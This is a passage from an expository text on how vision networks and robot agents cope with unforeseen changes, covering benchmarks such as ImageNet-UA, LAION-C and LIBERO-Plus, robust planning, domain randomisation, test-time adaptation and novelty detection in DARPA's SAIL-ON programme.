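The experiments so far measure average performance under corruptions that weren't designed to make the network fail. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2019) measures worst-case performance. The latest version of its benchmark, ImageNet-UA, has eight core attacks that developers may not train on. In the snow attack, for example, a program adjusts the brightness of individual snowflakes to make the network as likely as possible to fail. Other attacks overlay wood-grain rings or coloured polygons, warp the image, or alter its JPEG encoding.

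The score is the average accuracy over the set $\mathbf{A}$ of attacks, each at a fixed strength $\epsilon_A$:

$$\mathrm{UA2}=\frac{1}{|\mathbf{A}|}\sum_{A\in\mathbf{A}}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\epsilon_A,f).$$

The next table compares this score with accuracy on unaltered images and under an ordinary $L_\infty$ attack, which can change each pixel value by up to 4 levels. ConvNeXt-V2 and DINOv2 are newer and larger networks, and DINOv2 learned from a very large collection of unlabelled images. All figures are percentages.

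| Network and training | Unaltered images | $L_\infty$ attack | Eight unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.1 | 0.0 | 1.6 |
| ResNet-50, $L_\infty$ adversarial | 54.5 | 38.9 | 10.0 |
| ResNet-50, $L_2$ adversarial | 56.1 | 34.1 | 13.9 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large | 87.3 | 0.0 | 19.2 |
| DINOv2 | 86.1 | 15.3 | 27.7 |

Adversarial training gave ResNet-50 some protection, but the network still failed on most attacked images and lost at least 20 points of accuracy on unaltered ones. After $L_2$ training, accuracy rose from zero to 39.7% against the JPEG attack but only to 0.3% against the polygons. This fits the idea that protection transfers better to attacks that resemble those used in training. Like $L_2$ attacks, the JPEG attack makes many small changes spread across the image, while the polygons cover parts of it with strong new shapes.

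ConvNeXt-V2 did better than both adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 against the unforeseen attacks, although it had no resistance to the $L_\infty$ attack. Testing a model against one well-studied attack is therefore a poor substitute for testing it against several unfamiliar ones.

Combining methods helped on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. When Kaufmann and colleagues added PixMix, a form of augmentation, to $L_\infty$ training, accuracy rose from 37.3% to 45.1% against unforeseen attacks and from 89.3% to 91.4% on unaltered images. In a separate test on 100 ImageNet classes, the best method combined training against attacks limited by an estimate of how different two images look to people with the penalty on feature variation proposed by Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal. This combination reached 29.5% accuracy, compared with 22.6% for the best ordinary adversarial training method.

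Adversarial training can reduce tolerance to accidental changes. In a comparison by Rusak and colleagues, it lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 29.1%, with especially large losses on fog and contrast. Part of the drop reflects a general loss of accuracy, since the adversarially trained network also scored about 15 percentage points lower on unaltered images.

These results are compatible because the two benchmarks measure different things. Kaufmann and colleagues found that accuracy on ImageNet-C correlated with accuracy on random, unoptimised versions of their attacks. Results on the optimised versions looked more like those on ordinary adversarial attacks. A shop's agent may therefore need different training to withstand fraudsters than to withstand changes made by the shop's own database team.

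### Broader training data

Developers can also collect a wider range of images instead of altering the ones they have. Taori and colleagues compared 204 ImageNet models, including 30 trained on substantially more data, on test sets of unmodified photographs from other sources. To separate robustness from general accuracy, they defined effective robustness as

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

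where $\mathrm{acc}_1$ and $\mathrm{acc}_2$ are a model's accuracies on the standard and new test sets. The function $\beta$ predicts the second from the first, based on models with no special robustness training. If ordinary models that score 80% on the standard test usually score 68% on the new one, a model that scores 80% and 71% has an effective robustness of three points.

Training on more varied data was the only method that helped on several of these test sets, and the gains were small and inconsistent. On ImageNetV2, a repeat of the original ImageNet test with new photographs, the accuracy of one network trained with 300 million extra images dropped by 7.5 points instead of the usual 8.6. Another network trained on the same extra images did slightly worse than expected from its accuracy on the original test.

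Robustness to artificial corruptions correlated weakly with these results on ImageNetV2 (0.24) and more strongly on two test sets of still frames from videos (0.61 and 0.52). Taori and colleagues warn against treating such correlations as causal. A model's accuracy on blurred or brightened images helped to predict its performance on some of the new test sets, but training on blur or brightness did not give it substantial effective robustness there.

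Larger datasets seemed more useful in the test of dissimilar corruptions. Mintun and colleagues tested a network trained on about a billion Instagram images. Its error was 38.1% on ImageNet-C and 39.2% on the dissimilar corruptions, so it kept almost all of its advantage over the ordinary ResNet-50. It was also a larger network, which may explain part of that advantage.

Another possible explanation for such results is that the network was trained on the same kinds of corruption that appear in the test, since a billion photographs from the internet will include foggy, blurred and badly compressed ones. The experiment with mixtures of noise and blur suggests that even a small share of such images could be enough.

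### LAION-C and the problem of familiar corruptions

Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that most ImageNet-C corruptions are no longer novel for models trained on web-scale data. Their replacement test, named after LAION, a family of huge web image collections, uses six artificial distortions that they considered too strange to be common online, each at five strengths. To make the task manageable for human participants, they grouped 285 ImageNet classes into 16 broad ones, such as bird, boat and chair. The full test contains more than 130,000 images.

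The researchers evaluated 58 vision models and 19 people. Each person had 2.5 seconds to look at each image and two more to choose a class, and could earn a bonus for good performance. Together, they completed 11,400 trials.

The researchers also fine-tuned one large model on the distortions to check that the distorted images still contained enough information to identify the objects. The model had already trained on two billion LAION images. The table gives its accuracy before and after fine-tuning, and compares the best of the 58 models with the best person.

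| Distortion | What it does | Before | After | Best model against best person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Rebuilds the image from tiny pictures of similar colour | 45.2% | 80.6% | Similar |
| Vertical lines | Redraws it as bent line segments | 51.2% | 93.6% | Similar, but people win at the greatest strength |
| Glitched | Shifts horizontal strips and colour channels | 69.8% | 96.8% | Similar |
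| Luminance checkerboard | Changes the brightness of squares in a grid | 88.2% | 97.8% | Model far ahead |
| Geometric shapes | Covers it with overlapping shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% | Model far ahead |
| Stickers | Pastes patches of other images over it | 24.6% | 67.4% | Model far ahead |

Li and colleagues describe a reversal from a few years earlier, when people easily outperformed models on distorted images. The comparison favours the models somewhat, because it takes the best of 58 models and the best of only 19 people for each condition. The short viewing time may also have held people back. Even so, the models' lead on half of the distortions was large, which is good evidence that some models cope well with images that confuse people.

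The models also made different mistakes from people. The researchers measured how often models and people got the same images wrong, on a scale from 0 (no more agreement than chance) to 1 (perfect agreement). Scores ranged from 0 to 0.4. A developer who inspects distorted images by eye may therefore be poor at predicting which ones a model will get wrong.

### Is difficulty evidence of novelty?

Li and colleagues use three checks to show that their distortions are less familiar to web-trained models than those in ImageNet-C. First, they searched LAION for images resembling the ImageNet-C corruptions and easily found them. Second, they found that models did consistently well on a 16-class version of ImageNet-C, but their scores on the new test were lower on average and varied much more. Third, they measured how far each test was from LAION using the Fréchet inception distance, which compares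 the averages and spreads of two sets of image features. The distance was about 70 for the new test and 40 for ImageNet-C.

Difficulty alone is weak evidence that a distortion is unfamiliar, because an image can be hard to recognise for other reasons. No classifier can recognise the object in a completely black image, however many black images it trained on. The test's designers also made it hard on purpose, raising the distortion strengths until either people or a standard vision model did no better than guessing. But Mintun and colleagues matched the difficulty of their old and new corruptions for a network with ordinary training, so a method's smaller gain on the new ones was better evidence that they were unfamiliar.

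The fine-tuning experiment partly answers this objection. If the distortions had destroyed the information needed to recognise the objects, fine-tuning could not have raised accuracy on vertical lines from 51% to 94%. That gain is better evidence that the distortion was unfamiliar than the initial score alone. But fine-tuning can also improve accuracy on a familiar distortion, particularly a rare or severe one. A stronger test would fine-tune the same model on ImageNet-C corruptions of equal initial difficulty and compare the gains.

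The checks based on search and distance also have limits. A search can prove that a corruption is present in a collection, but not that it is absent. Photomosaics and glitch art, for instance, both exist on the web. The Fréchet distance compares whole collections, so it can be large even if one of them contains a few close matches to the other. In the experiments by Mintun and colleagues, a distance between averages predicted errors poorly for this reason.

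The three checks and the fine-tuning experiment make it likely that the LAION-C distortions were less familiar to these models than fog or blur, but do not show that the distortions were entirely new. The evidence that they were less familiar is strongest for vertical lines and stickers, where fine-tuning raised accuracy by more than 40 points. It is weakest for the luminance checkerboard, which the model handled well before fine-tuning. The model may have learned from similar images or generalised well to new ones, and its score alone is not enough to tell which.

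The question is even harder for commercial multimodal models, which process text and images, because outsiders usually cannot search their training data. Li and colleagues tested two, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on a sample of their images and report that the distortions were challenging for both. Both models date from 2024, so these results are a poor guide to models in use at the end of 2026. A high score from a newer model would also be harder to interpret, because its training data might include the published LAION-C images. The researchers ask developers not to train on them, but a shop that buys access to such a model cannot check whether the developer complied.

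## Training agents that act over many steps

An agent's actions change what it observes later, unlike the answers of the image networks in the previous section. Suppose the shop buys a robot arm to move returned coats from a crate to a shelf. If the arm knocks the crate sideways, every later camera image shows the crate in an unfamiliar position, which makes another mistake more likely.

### How errors compound

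Suppose the job takes 100 steps, the arm gets each one right 99% of the time, and a single failure ruins the job. If the steps are independent, the arm succeeds with probability

$$0.99^{100}\approx0.37 .$$

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 100-step task about 37% of the time, assuming that errors are independent and any error makes the task fail. A perturbation that lowers the reliability of each step to 98% reduces the completion rate to about 13%. The same drop in reliability would lower a classifier's accuracy by one percentage point.

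Recovering from mistakes greatly improves the arm's success rate. If the arm corrects nine out of ten mistakes before they do lasting harm, it succeeds about 90% of the time without the perturbation and 82% with it.

Real steps are not independent, because one mistake can lead to others. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, studied this problem in agents that learn by copying an expert's recorded actions. Suppose the agent picks a wrong action with probability $\epsilon$ in the situations that the expert gets into, and each of $T$ steps costs at most 1. The agent's total cost $J(\pi)$ then satisfies

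$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T^2\epsilon$$

where $J(\pi^*)$ is the expert's cost. One factor of $T$ counts the chances to make a mistake, and the other counts the later steps that a mistake can spoil. With 100 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, the extra cost can be as high as 10. In some tasks the cost really does grow with the square of $T$.

The bound improves if the expert could recover from any single mistake at an extra cost of at most $u$. If the agent's error rate is $\epsilon$ in the situations its own actions lead to, the total extra cost is at most $uT\epsilon$. With $u=3$ and the same numbers as before, this bound is 0.3.

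Ross and colleagues developed dataset aggregation, or DAgger, to lower the error rate in those situations. The agent first trains on the expert's runs. It then acts for itself, and the expert labels every situation the agent reaches with the right action. The agent retrains on all the data collected so far, and the cycle repeats. For the warehouse arm, someone would mark the right movement for images in which the crate has already moved.

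Asking an expert does not always help. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can prevent errors from growing quadratically with the number of steps in the worst case, even if it can query the expert. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that when actions are continuous, such as a robot's joint movements, errors can grow exponentially, even in systems that look benign. But plain copying avoids this exponential growth if the expert's data cover a wide enough range of situations.

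DAgger adds only situations that occur in the training environment. If the camera lens was clean throughout training, the agent still has no examples of images from a scratched one. The methods below add alterations on purpose.

### Planning for the worst case

A Markov decision process describes a task by its states, the available actions, the rewards and the probability of each next state. A robust Markov decision process replaces the single set of probabilities with an uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$, which contains every version of the probabilities that the designers consider possible. The planner takes this set as its input and looks for the policy with the best worst-case return:

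$$\pi_{\mathcal{U}}^*=\arg\max_\pi\ \min_{P\in\mathcal{U}}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as a game in which one player chooses the policy and an opponent chooses the probabilities that hurt it most.

A standard way to solve the problem is to estimate the value $V(s)$ of each state and repeatedly update the estimates:

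$$V(s)\leftarrow\max_a\min_{P\in\mathcal{U}}\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)V(s')\Big].$$

According to *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024), robust planning differs from ordinary planning only in that it searches for the worst transition probabilities $P$. The update assumes rectangularity, which lets an opponent choose the worst probabilities separately for each state and action.

Suppose a delivery robot in the warehouse can take a shortcut over a wet floor or a longer dry route. The shortcut earns 10 points if the robot stays upright and loses 10 if it slips, so with slip probability $p$ it earns $10-20p$ on average. The dry route always earns 6. If the designers think $p$ lies between 5% and 30%, the shortcut's average is between 4 and 9 points. Its worst case is below 6, so the robust planner takes the dry route. On a day when $p$ is 5%, the robot then earns 3 points less per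 trip than it would average on the shortcut.

Now suppose the designers had set the range of slip probabilities at 5% to 15%. The shortcut's worst case would be 7 points, and the robot would take it. If a burst pipe then raised the slip probability to 60%, the robot would lose 2 points per trip on average. The worst-case calculation would not protect against this because it covers slip probabilities only up to 15%.

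A larger set covers more accidents but makes the robot more cautious. A rectangular set adds to the caution, because the opponent can combine the worst probabilities for every state even if they could never occur together. In an experiment in *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018), an ordinary policy had a worst-case score of 31.51 under a rectangular set but 35.63 under a set that tied the states together. Robust planning for the rectangular set raised the worst-case score from 31.51 to 38.69, but may have lowered performance under other probabilities in the set.

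Planners can reduce excess caution by minimising the worst-case regret instead. With a slip probability between 5% and 30%, the dry route's largest regret is 3 points and the shortcut's is 2, so this planner picks the shortcut. *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) notes that this planner still commits to one policy in advance. In its example, a motor slips by an unknown amount between 0 and 1, and the best single policy takes the middle setting, with a worst-case regret of 1/4. The paper proposes preparing several policies for different parts of the uncertainty set and choosing among them as evidence comes in. This makes the robot less cautious within the set but doesn't add new perturbations to it.

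### Training against altered observations

The uncertainty sets so far describe how the world responds to actions. But a scratched lens changes only what the agent observes. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* (2026) also treats the link between states and observations as uncertain, and allows any link within a stated radius of the normal one.

To train for this, developers can let an opponent $\nu$ replace each observation $x_t$ with the most harmful one from a permitted set $B(x_t)$. The agent then learns the policy that achieves

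$$\max_\pi\ \min_{\nu}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r_t\Big],\qquad a_t\sim\pi(\nu(x_t)),\quad \nu(x_t)\in B(x_t).$$

The method resembles adversarial training for image networks, except that the opponent tries to lower the total reward instead of causing one wrong label. A small error in the apparent position of a coat may have no effect while a robot arm is far away, but make the arm miss if it occurs just before the arm reaches the coat.

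The size of the permitted set also matters here. If the warehouse arm trains with distance errors of up to 2 cm, it may learn to open its gripper wider and approach slowly. If the errors can reach 30 cm, the coat might be almost anywhere, and the policy with the best worst-case result may be not to reach for it. An arm trained for errors of up to 2 cm may well miss if a new camera mount causes an error of 5 cm. A limit on pixel changes has the same weakness, because even a slight movement of the camera can exceed it.

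### Randomising the simulator

Domain randomisation varies the simulator instead of searching for the worst case. Before each practice run, the program draws a list of settings $\lambda$, such as friction, the weight of an object and the position of the camera, from a distribution $P_\phi$. Training then maximises the average return over these settings:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{\lambda\sim P_\phi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta,\lambda}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big].$$

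Good average performance doesn't guarantee that the agent will do well in any particular setting, even within the chosen ranges. Outside those ranges, the designers can only hope that what the agent learned from varied training carries over.

Randomising training images can greatly reduce an agent's errors when it moves from a simulator to the real world. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) at OpenAI trained a network to estimate a cube's position from camera images. Without randomisation, its average error in the cube's orientation was 4° in simulation and 129° on real images. With randomisation, the errors were 7° and 8° respectively.

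Choosing the ranges by hand is difficult because, as OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a robot hand* (2019) explains, too little variation hinders transfer to the real robot and too much makes learning hard. OpenAI used a program to choose them instead. Each setting starts at a single value, which for the hand's physics came from measurements of the real robot. The program then moves one setting to the edge of its current range, draws the others at random, and tests the agent. Once it has enough results for that edge, it widens the range if the average score is above an upper threshold and narrows it if the score is below a lower one. By the end of training on the cube, gravity varied from 6 to 14 m/s² around the normal 9.8, and the cube's width varied from 4.9 to 6.6 cm.

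They measured the overall breadth of the ranges by

$$\mathcal{H}=\frac1d\sum_{i=1}^d\log(\phi_i^H-\phi_i^L)$$

where $\phi_i^L$ and $\phi_i^H$ are the lower and upper ends of the range for setting $i$, and $d$ is the number of settings. Doubling every range raises $\mathcal{H}$ by about 0.69. Gradual widening also saved time. Agents that trained on fixed, wide ranges from the start learned more slowly, and the wider the ranges, the longer they took.

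This method can only widen the ranges of settings that someone has listed. Other methods generate whole environments, such as mazes and race tracks. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) describes MAESTRO, which trains agents for two-player games. MAESTRO generates environments, estimates the agent's regret in each one against a particular opponent, and stores the environment-opponent pairs with the highest regret for further practice. Choosing pairs by regret instead of by low scores avoids wasting practice on impossible mazes.

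As training went on, the stored laser-tag arenas gained more walls and the race tracks more sharp turns. Samvelyan tested the agents on arenas designed by people and on Formula 1 tracks, none of which were used in training. But Boult and colleagues' objection to lists of transformations applies to such generators too. MiniHack, another system in the thesis, can build endless game levels, but only from a special language with commands for things such as rivers, lava and monsters.

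### The robot hand

OpenAI's five-fingered robot hand, trained entirely in simulation, is an older test of how far randomisation can go. A standard program worked out the solution to the Rubik's cube, so the hand only had to turn the cube over and rotate its faces. Akkaya and colleagues gave each version ten trials. In each trial, the hand started with a solved cube and had to apply the same scramble, which took 43 successful moves and is as difficult as solving the cube.

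| Training ranges | How the hand sensed the cube's faces | Average successful moves | Trials that reached half the scramble | Trials that completed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set by hand, about two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic, about two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic, months of training | Sensors in the cube | 17.8 | 30% | 10% |
| Automatic, months of training and the widest ranges | Sensors in the cube | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
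| Same as the row above | Cameras only | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

The best result, 20%, is two successes in ten trials. That would correspond to about 96% reliability per move if every move were equally reliable. Only the first two rows had the same amount of training, so the later improvement may come as much from extra computing as from wider ranges. A simpler task, in which the hand had to turn a block to a series of target positions, gives better evidence for the method. With the same training time, automatic ranges averaged 13.3 successes in a row, compared with 2.7 for manually set ranges.

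The block task also provided an accidental test of tolerance. A policy from OpenAI's earlier work had averaged 18.8 successes in a row, but it averaged 4.0 when the researchers ran it again on their updated equipment.

Akkaya and colleagues then tested the best version under conditions absent from its training. They put a rubber glove on the hand, tied some of its fingers together, covered it with a blanket, and poked the cube with a pen and a toy giraffe. The hand still completed several rotations and flips in every condition. OpenAI says it could perform most rotations and flips, though below its peak performance. MIT Technology Review's *A robot hand taught itself to solve a Rubik's Cube* reported that the hand solved the cube under these conditions, but Akkaya and colleagues report no complete solves. They also did not measure performance in these tests, so we don't know how much the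 glove or the tied fingers reduced it.

Some of the alterations were also more novel than others. Training had already varied friction, so a glove was partly a new example of a familiar change. Tied fingers seem further from anything in the training ranges.

The researchers used 10,000 simulated trials to measure the effect of sudden changes. When they disabled a random joint partway through, the failure rate jumped, then gradually fell as the hand continued, though never quite to the level of trials in which the joint had been disabled from the start. The network's weights stayed fixed, but it had a memory of recent events, which it used to adjust its movements. The real robot hand sometimes rotated the wrong face, then turned it back and carried on, the sort of recovery that keeps errors from compounding.

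### Robots controlled by vision-language-action models

Many newer robots use vision-language-action models, which follow written instructions. Researchers often test them on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as putting a bowl on a plate. High scores are weak evidence of tolerance. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the test tasks differ from the training tasks only in tiny shifts in where objects start.

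*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) altered the tasks in seven ways and built a benchmark of 10,030 variants. The table gives success rates for three of the ten models in its initial analysis.

| Alteration | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | 94.2% | 95.2% |
| Camera position | 59.7% | 15.8% | 4.3% |
| Starting position of the arm | 37.2% | 6.6% | 50.3% |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5% | 61.0% | 71.8% |
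| Lighting | 85.8% | 79.6% | 59.1% |
| Background | 92.4% | 78.5% | 80.0% |
| Image noise | 76.7% | 79.4% | 25.3% |
| Layout of objects | 77.1% | 70.4% | 34.3% |

Some of the differences come from whether the model uses a camera on the robot's wrist. A version of OpenVLA-OFT without the wrist camera scored only 16.8% when the main camera moved. The wrist camera moves with the arm, so its view of the gripper and the nearby object changes much less.

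Rewording the instruction seemed fairly harmless, but further tests suggested that this was because models were ignoring it. A model that ignores its instructions will pass any test that only rewords them. When Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, its success rate on one group of tasks hardly changed. When they asked for tomato sauce instead of the usual alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and models tended to carry on with the original task.

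Zhou and colleagues similarly found that models reached for a bottle of salad dressing after the researchers removed it, and made nearly the same movements when the instruction was a string of random letters. These tests show what a model relies on, but they don't measure tolerance, because the original task is no longer possible or no longer stated. Moving an object is a fairer test. Success rates for OpenVLA and π0 fell to zero once the displacement exceeded 0.2 of the simulator's units, while the newer π0.5 tolerated shifts up to about 0.4. In one group of tasks with altered positions, π0.5 succeeded 38% of the time and the other two never did.

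Training on altered tasks improved success under some alterations much more than others. Fei and colleagues fine-tuned a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful runs from their own generator, and its overall score on the benchmark rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. Success with a moved camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but success with a different starting position rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. The training data and the test came from the same kind of generator, so these gains are not evidence that the model tolerates families of perturbations held out of training.

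The gap may arise because moving the camera leaves the correct movements unchanged, while an arm that starts elsewhere has to move differently. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) offers some support. It describes movements relative to the current situation instead of in fixed room coordinates, so that similar intended movements produce similar commands. Its model reached 66.0% with altered starting positions and 69.7% with a moved camera. These were still its weakest results, compared with 98.3% for changes in lighting.

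Overall scores have improved since the first tests. The best model in Fei and colleagues' original comparison, before their extra training, scored 69.6% on LIBERO-Plus. Another recent model, in *RoboSeed* (2026), scored 80.03% on LIBERO-Plus without training on the altered tasks, and 96.75% on LIBERO.

*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a harsher benchmark, tested seven models on 22 perturbations, each at three strengths. It also altered the robot's sense of its own position and the commands sent to its motors. Success rates fell from between 79% and 97% on ordinary tasks to between 40% and 63%, and each model lost between 35% and 50% of its original score. The average loss was 67% of the original score when part of the view was blocked, 61% when the gripper's reported position contained errors, and 52% when commands were delayed.

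These averages hide some near-total failures. π0.5 had the best overall score, but under motion blur it kept 67% of its original score at the mildest strength, 36% at the middle one and 0.5% at the strongest. Another model, TBD-VLA, kept about 68% at all three strengths.

The results also complicate the claim that models ignore language. OpenVLA-OFT kept about two-thirds of its score under the other changes to its instruction, but only 0.4% when the instruction contained distracting content. A model that ignored the words would not have been affected. OpenVLA-OFT may be sensitive to the form of an instruction without following its meaning.

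Chen and colleagues applied one perturbation at a time, but a deployed robot may face several at once. When Fei and colleagues combined perturbations in pairs, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded less often than expected from its results on each perturbation alone. A robot that can handle either a dim room or a slightly moved camera may therefore still fail when both occur together.

### What success rates conceal

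A robot can also complete its task but do it less well. *Is Success All You Need?* (Higham, Izzo and colleagues, 2026) measured how the LIBERO-Plus alterations changed the robot's movements in successful runs only. In one run with a moved camera, which the benchmark counts as a success, π0.5 dropped a bowl, picked it up again and put it on the plate.

The clearest example compares π0.5 with another recent model, VLANeXt, on ten tasks. The changes in the table are increases over each model's own successful runs with the normal camera. Jerk measures how abruptly the arm's acceleration changes, and high jerk can wear out the machinery.

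| With the camera moved | π0.5 | VLANeXt |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 69.7% | 68.0% |
| Increase in duration | 22.5% | 4.2% |
| Increase in average jerk | 24.1% | 3.2% |
| Increase in gripper movement | 37.8% | 2.5% |

The two models look almost equally tolerant by success rate, but π0.5's successful runs became much slower and rougher. Across all models, tasks and alterations, larger falls in success tended to come with larger changes in behaviour, though the correlation was only moderate (a rank correlation of 0.56 for gripper movement). Moving the camera also made successful runs less consistent for every model and group of tasks.

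Some other alterations made successful runs more alike, but this may not be an improvement. Higham and colleagues suggest that a robot might normally succeed either cleanly or by recovering from a bad grasp. If an alteration stops it from recovering, the runs with a bad grasp fail, and only the clean ones are left to compare.

Their measurements come from simulation, and extra gripper movement is only an indirect sign of dropped objects or repeated grasps. The results still affect how a buyer should define regret for a robot. The run with the dropped bowl has no regret if the loss counts only whether the bowl reaches the plate, but it has some if the loss also counts time, wear and breakages. With a glass bowl, the same run might have been a failure.

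## Detecting novelty and adapting after deployment

Adversarial training and randomised simulators prepare an agent before deployment, and the agent then follows a fixed policy. An agent can also respond to novelty during deployment by detecting a change and then adjusting its behaviour or stopping.

### Adjusting a network without labels

Adaptation is hard because nobody labels a deployed agent's inputs with the right answers. Test-time adaptation is a group of methods that adjust a trained network during use, with only the new inputs to go on. The simplest of them updates the network's normalisation statistics. Many image networks rescale each internal feature $h$ to

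$$\hat h=\gamma\,\frac{h-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the feature's mean and standard deviation, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are a scale and an offset that the network learned. After training, the network normally keeps the $\mu$ and $\sigma$ of its training images. Suppose these are 10 and 2, and a scratch on the warehouse arm's camera lens halves every value of the feature and then lowers it by 1. A coat that used to give 12, one standard deviation above the mean, now gives 5. By the old statistics, that is 2.5 standard deviations below the mean. Recent images have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1, so with updated statistics the coat is again one standard deviation above.

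This correction assumes that the lens caused the shift. If the warehouse handles black coats all morning, the feature's mean may fall too, and updating the mean would erase a real difference between black coats and others. Consecutive camera frames are an especially poor sample because they show almost the same scene. Developers can average over a longer period or blend the old statistics with the new, but then the correction takes longer.

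Other methods also change some of the network's weights, using the entropy of its predictions:

$$H(p)=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k .$$

Entropy is high when the network's prediction is uncertain. A prediction of 60% against 40% has an entropy of 0.67, and one of 90% against 10% has an entropy of 0.33. Predictions tend to be less certain on altered images, so the program computes the average entropy of the predictions on a batch of new images and slightly adjusts a few weights (often only $\gamma$ and $\beta$) to lower it. It then repeats this with the next batch.

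A case with two classes shows when this works. Suppose the network gives each coat a score $z$ and calls the coat damaged with probability $p=1/(1+e^{-z})$, so a positive score means "damaged". Then

$$\frac{dH}{dz}=-z\,p(1-p).$$

Lowering the entropy therefore raises positive scores and lowers negative ones. For a single coat, the update can only strengthen the answer the network already gives. The update can correct a mistake only through weights that also affect other coats.

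Suppose three damaged coats have scores of −0.2, 1.0 and 1.5, where a positive score means "damaged", and the program can adjust a single offset that it adds to every score. The two correct answers outweigh the wrong one, so the offset rises until the first coat's score is also positive. If a deeper scratch had lowered all three scores by a further 1.5, to −1.7, −0.5 and 0, the offset would fall instead, and the network would classify all three coats as undamaged with increasing confidence.

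In this failure, the model adapts towards its own errors. Entropy keeps falling while accuracy gets worse, so the program can't detect the problem. For example, a network that labels every coat undamaged with complete certainty has an entropy of zero, the best possible value. Developers can skip inputs the network is very unsure about, limit which weights may change, or restore the original weights at intervals. These precautions slow the drift, but the network still has no correct labels to learn from.

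An agent that acts has one more source of information, because it knows which commands it gave. Suppose an encoder $e$ turns each image into features for the policy. Developers can train a second component, $g$, to look at two consecutive images and work out which action $a_t$ came between them. The loss is

$$L=\ell\big(g(e(x_t),e(x_{t+1})),\,a_t\big).$$

After deployment, the arm receives no reward, but it can still compute this loss after every movement and adjust the encoder to reduce it. Learning to recognise its own movements through a scratched lens may restore the features that the policy needs.

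This type of self-supervised update suits changes in what the agent sees. If a wiring fault makes the arm move left when commanded to move right, the recorded command no longer describes the movement, and the update may distort the encoder to make the two match. The policy also stays the same, so the agent keeps choosing the actions that were right before the fault.

### Stopping when an input looks unfamiliar

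A more cautious design scores each input for unfamiliarity and takes a safe action if the score exceeds a threshold. For the refund agent, the score might be the share of unknown field names in a record, and the safe action is to pass the case to staff. Lowering the threshold catches more altered records but sends staff more ordinary ones.

Suppose the shop handles 1,000 refunds a day. Passing a case to staff costs £2, and each altered record the agent processes without raising an alarm costs £20. The table compares a day when 1% of records are altered with a day when all of them are, such as the day after the database team renames the field.

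| Detector | Ordinary records flagged | Altered records flagged | Cost with 1% altered | Cost with all altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | £200 | £20,000 |
| High threshold | 1% | 60% | £112 | £9,200 |
| Low threshold | 10% | 95% | £227 | £2,900 |

When 1% of inputs are altered, the low threshold costs more than having no detector, because staff spend most of their time on false alarms. After the renaming, the low threshold is by far the cheapest choice. To pick the better threshold, the shop would need to know how often such changes happen, which it can't know for novel changes.

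The calculation also assumes that the agent gets altered records wrong. If it tolerates them, a missed alarm does no harm and both detectors only add work for staff. The fallback works only if the agent has a safe action to take. The refund agent can wait for a colleague, but an agent balancing a pole has to push the cart left or right every 0.02 seconds.

### How SAIL-ON tested its agents

The largest test of detection and adaptation was SAIL-ON, the DARPA programme that also produced the novelty hierarchy. In DARPA's 2019 announcement of the programme, *Teaching AI Systems to Adapt to Dynamic Environments*, its manager Ted Senator said an AI system should first recognise that the world has changed, then characterise the change, adapt its response, and finally update its model of the world.

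SAIL-ON selected ten teams to design agents and six to evaluate them. As Holder and colleagues explain, the same people had often done both jobs in earlier research, so the novelties were not truly unanticipated. The programme therefore separated the two groups and hid the novelties and the methods for generating them from the designers. Each agent also had to work in several domains, which made it harder to tailor it to one game. The domains included Angry Birds, CartPole, Minecraft, Monopoly and image recognition. By the end, every agent had to handle all eight types of novelty in three domains and in a separate military one.

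In *Measuring the Performance of Open-World AI Systems*, Pinto, Renz and colleagues describe a trial for agents trained only on normal tasks. The agent attempts a series of tasks once each, in a fixed order. At a point the agent doesn't know in advance, the tasks switch to an altered version and stay that way until the end. After each task, the agent estimates the probability that a change has occurred, and an estimate above its stated threshold counts as a detection. After the trial, the evaluators reset the agent so that it carries nothing over to the next one.

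The evaluators also run a baseline agent through the same series. This agent is state-of-the-art at the normal task but has no mechanism for handling novelty. Its results show how much the change harms an ordinary system, which the tested agent's score alone cannot show. The evaluators repeat the trial many times, varying when the change occurs.

The procedure is easier for the agents than deployment would be, because Pinto and colleagues assume that the agents know there will be only one change per trial. In deployment, the shop's database team might rename a field and then restore the old name a week later.

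### Scoring detection and recovery

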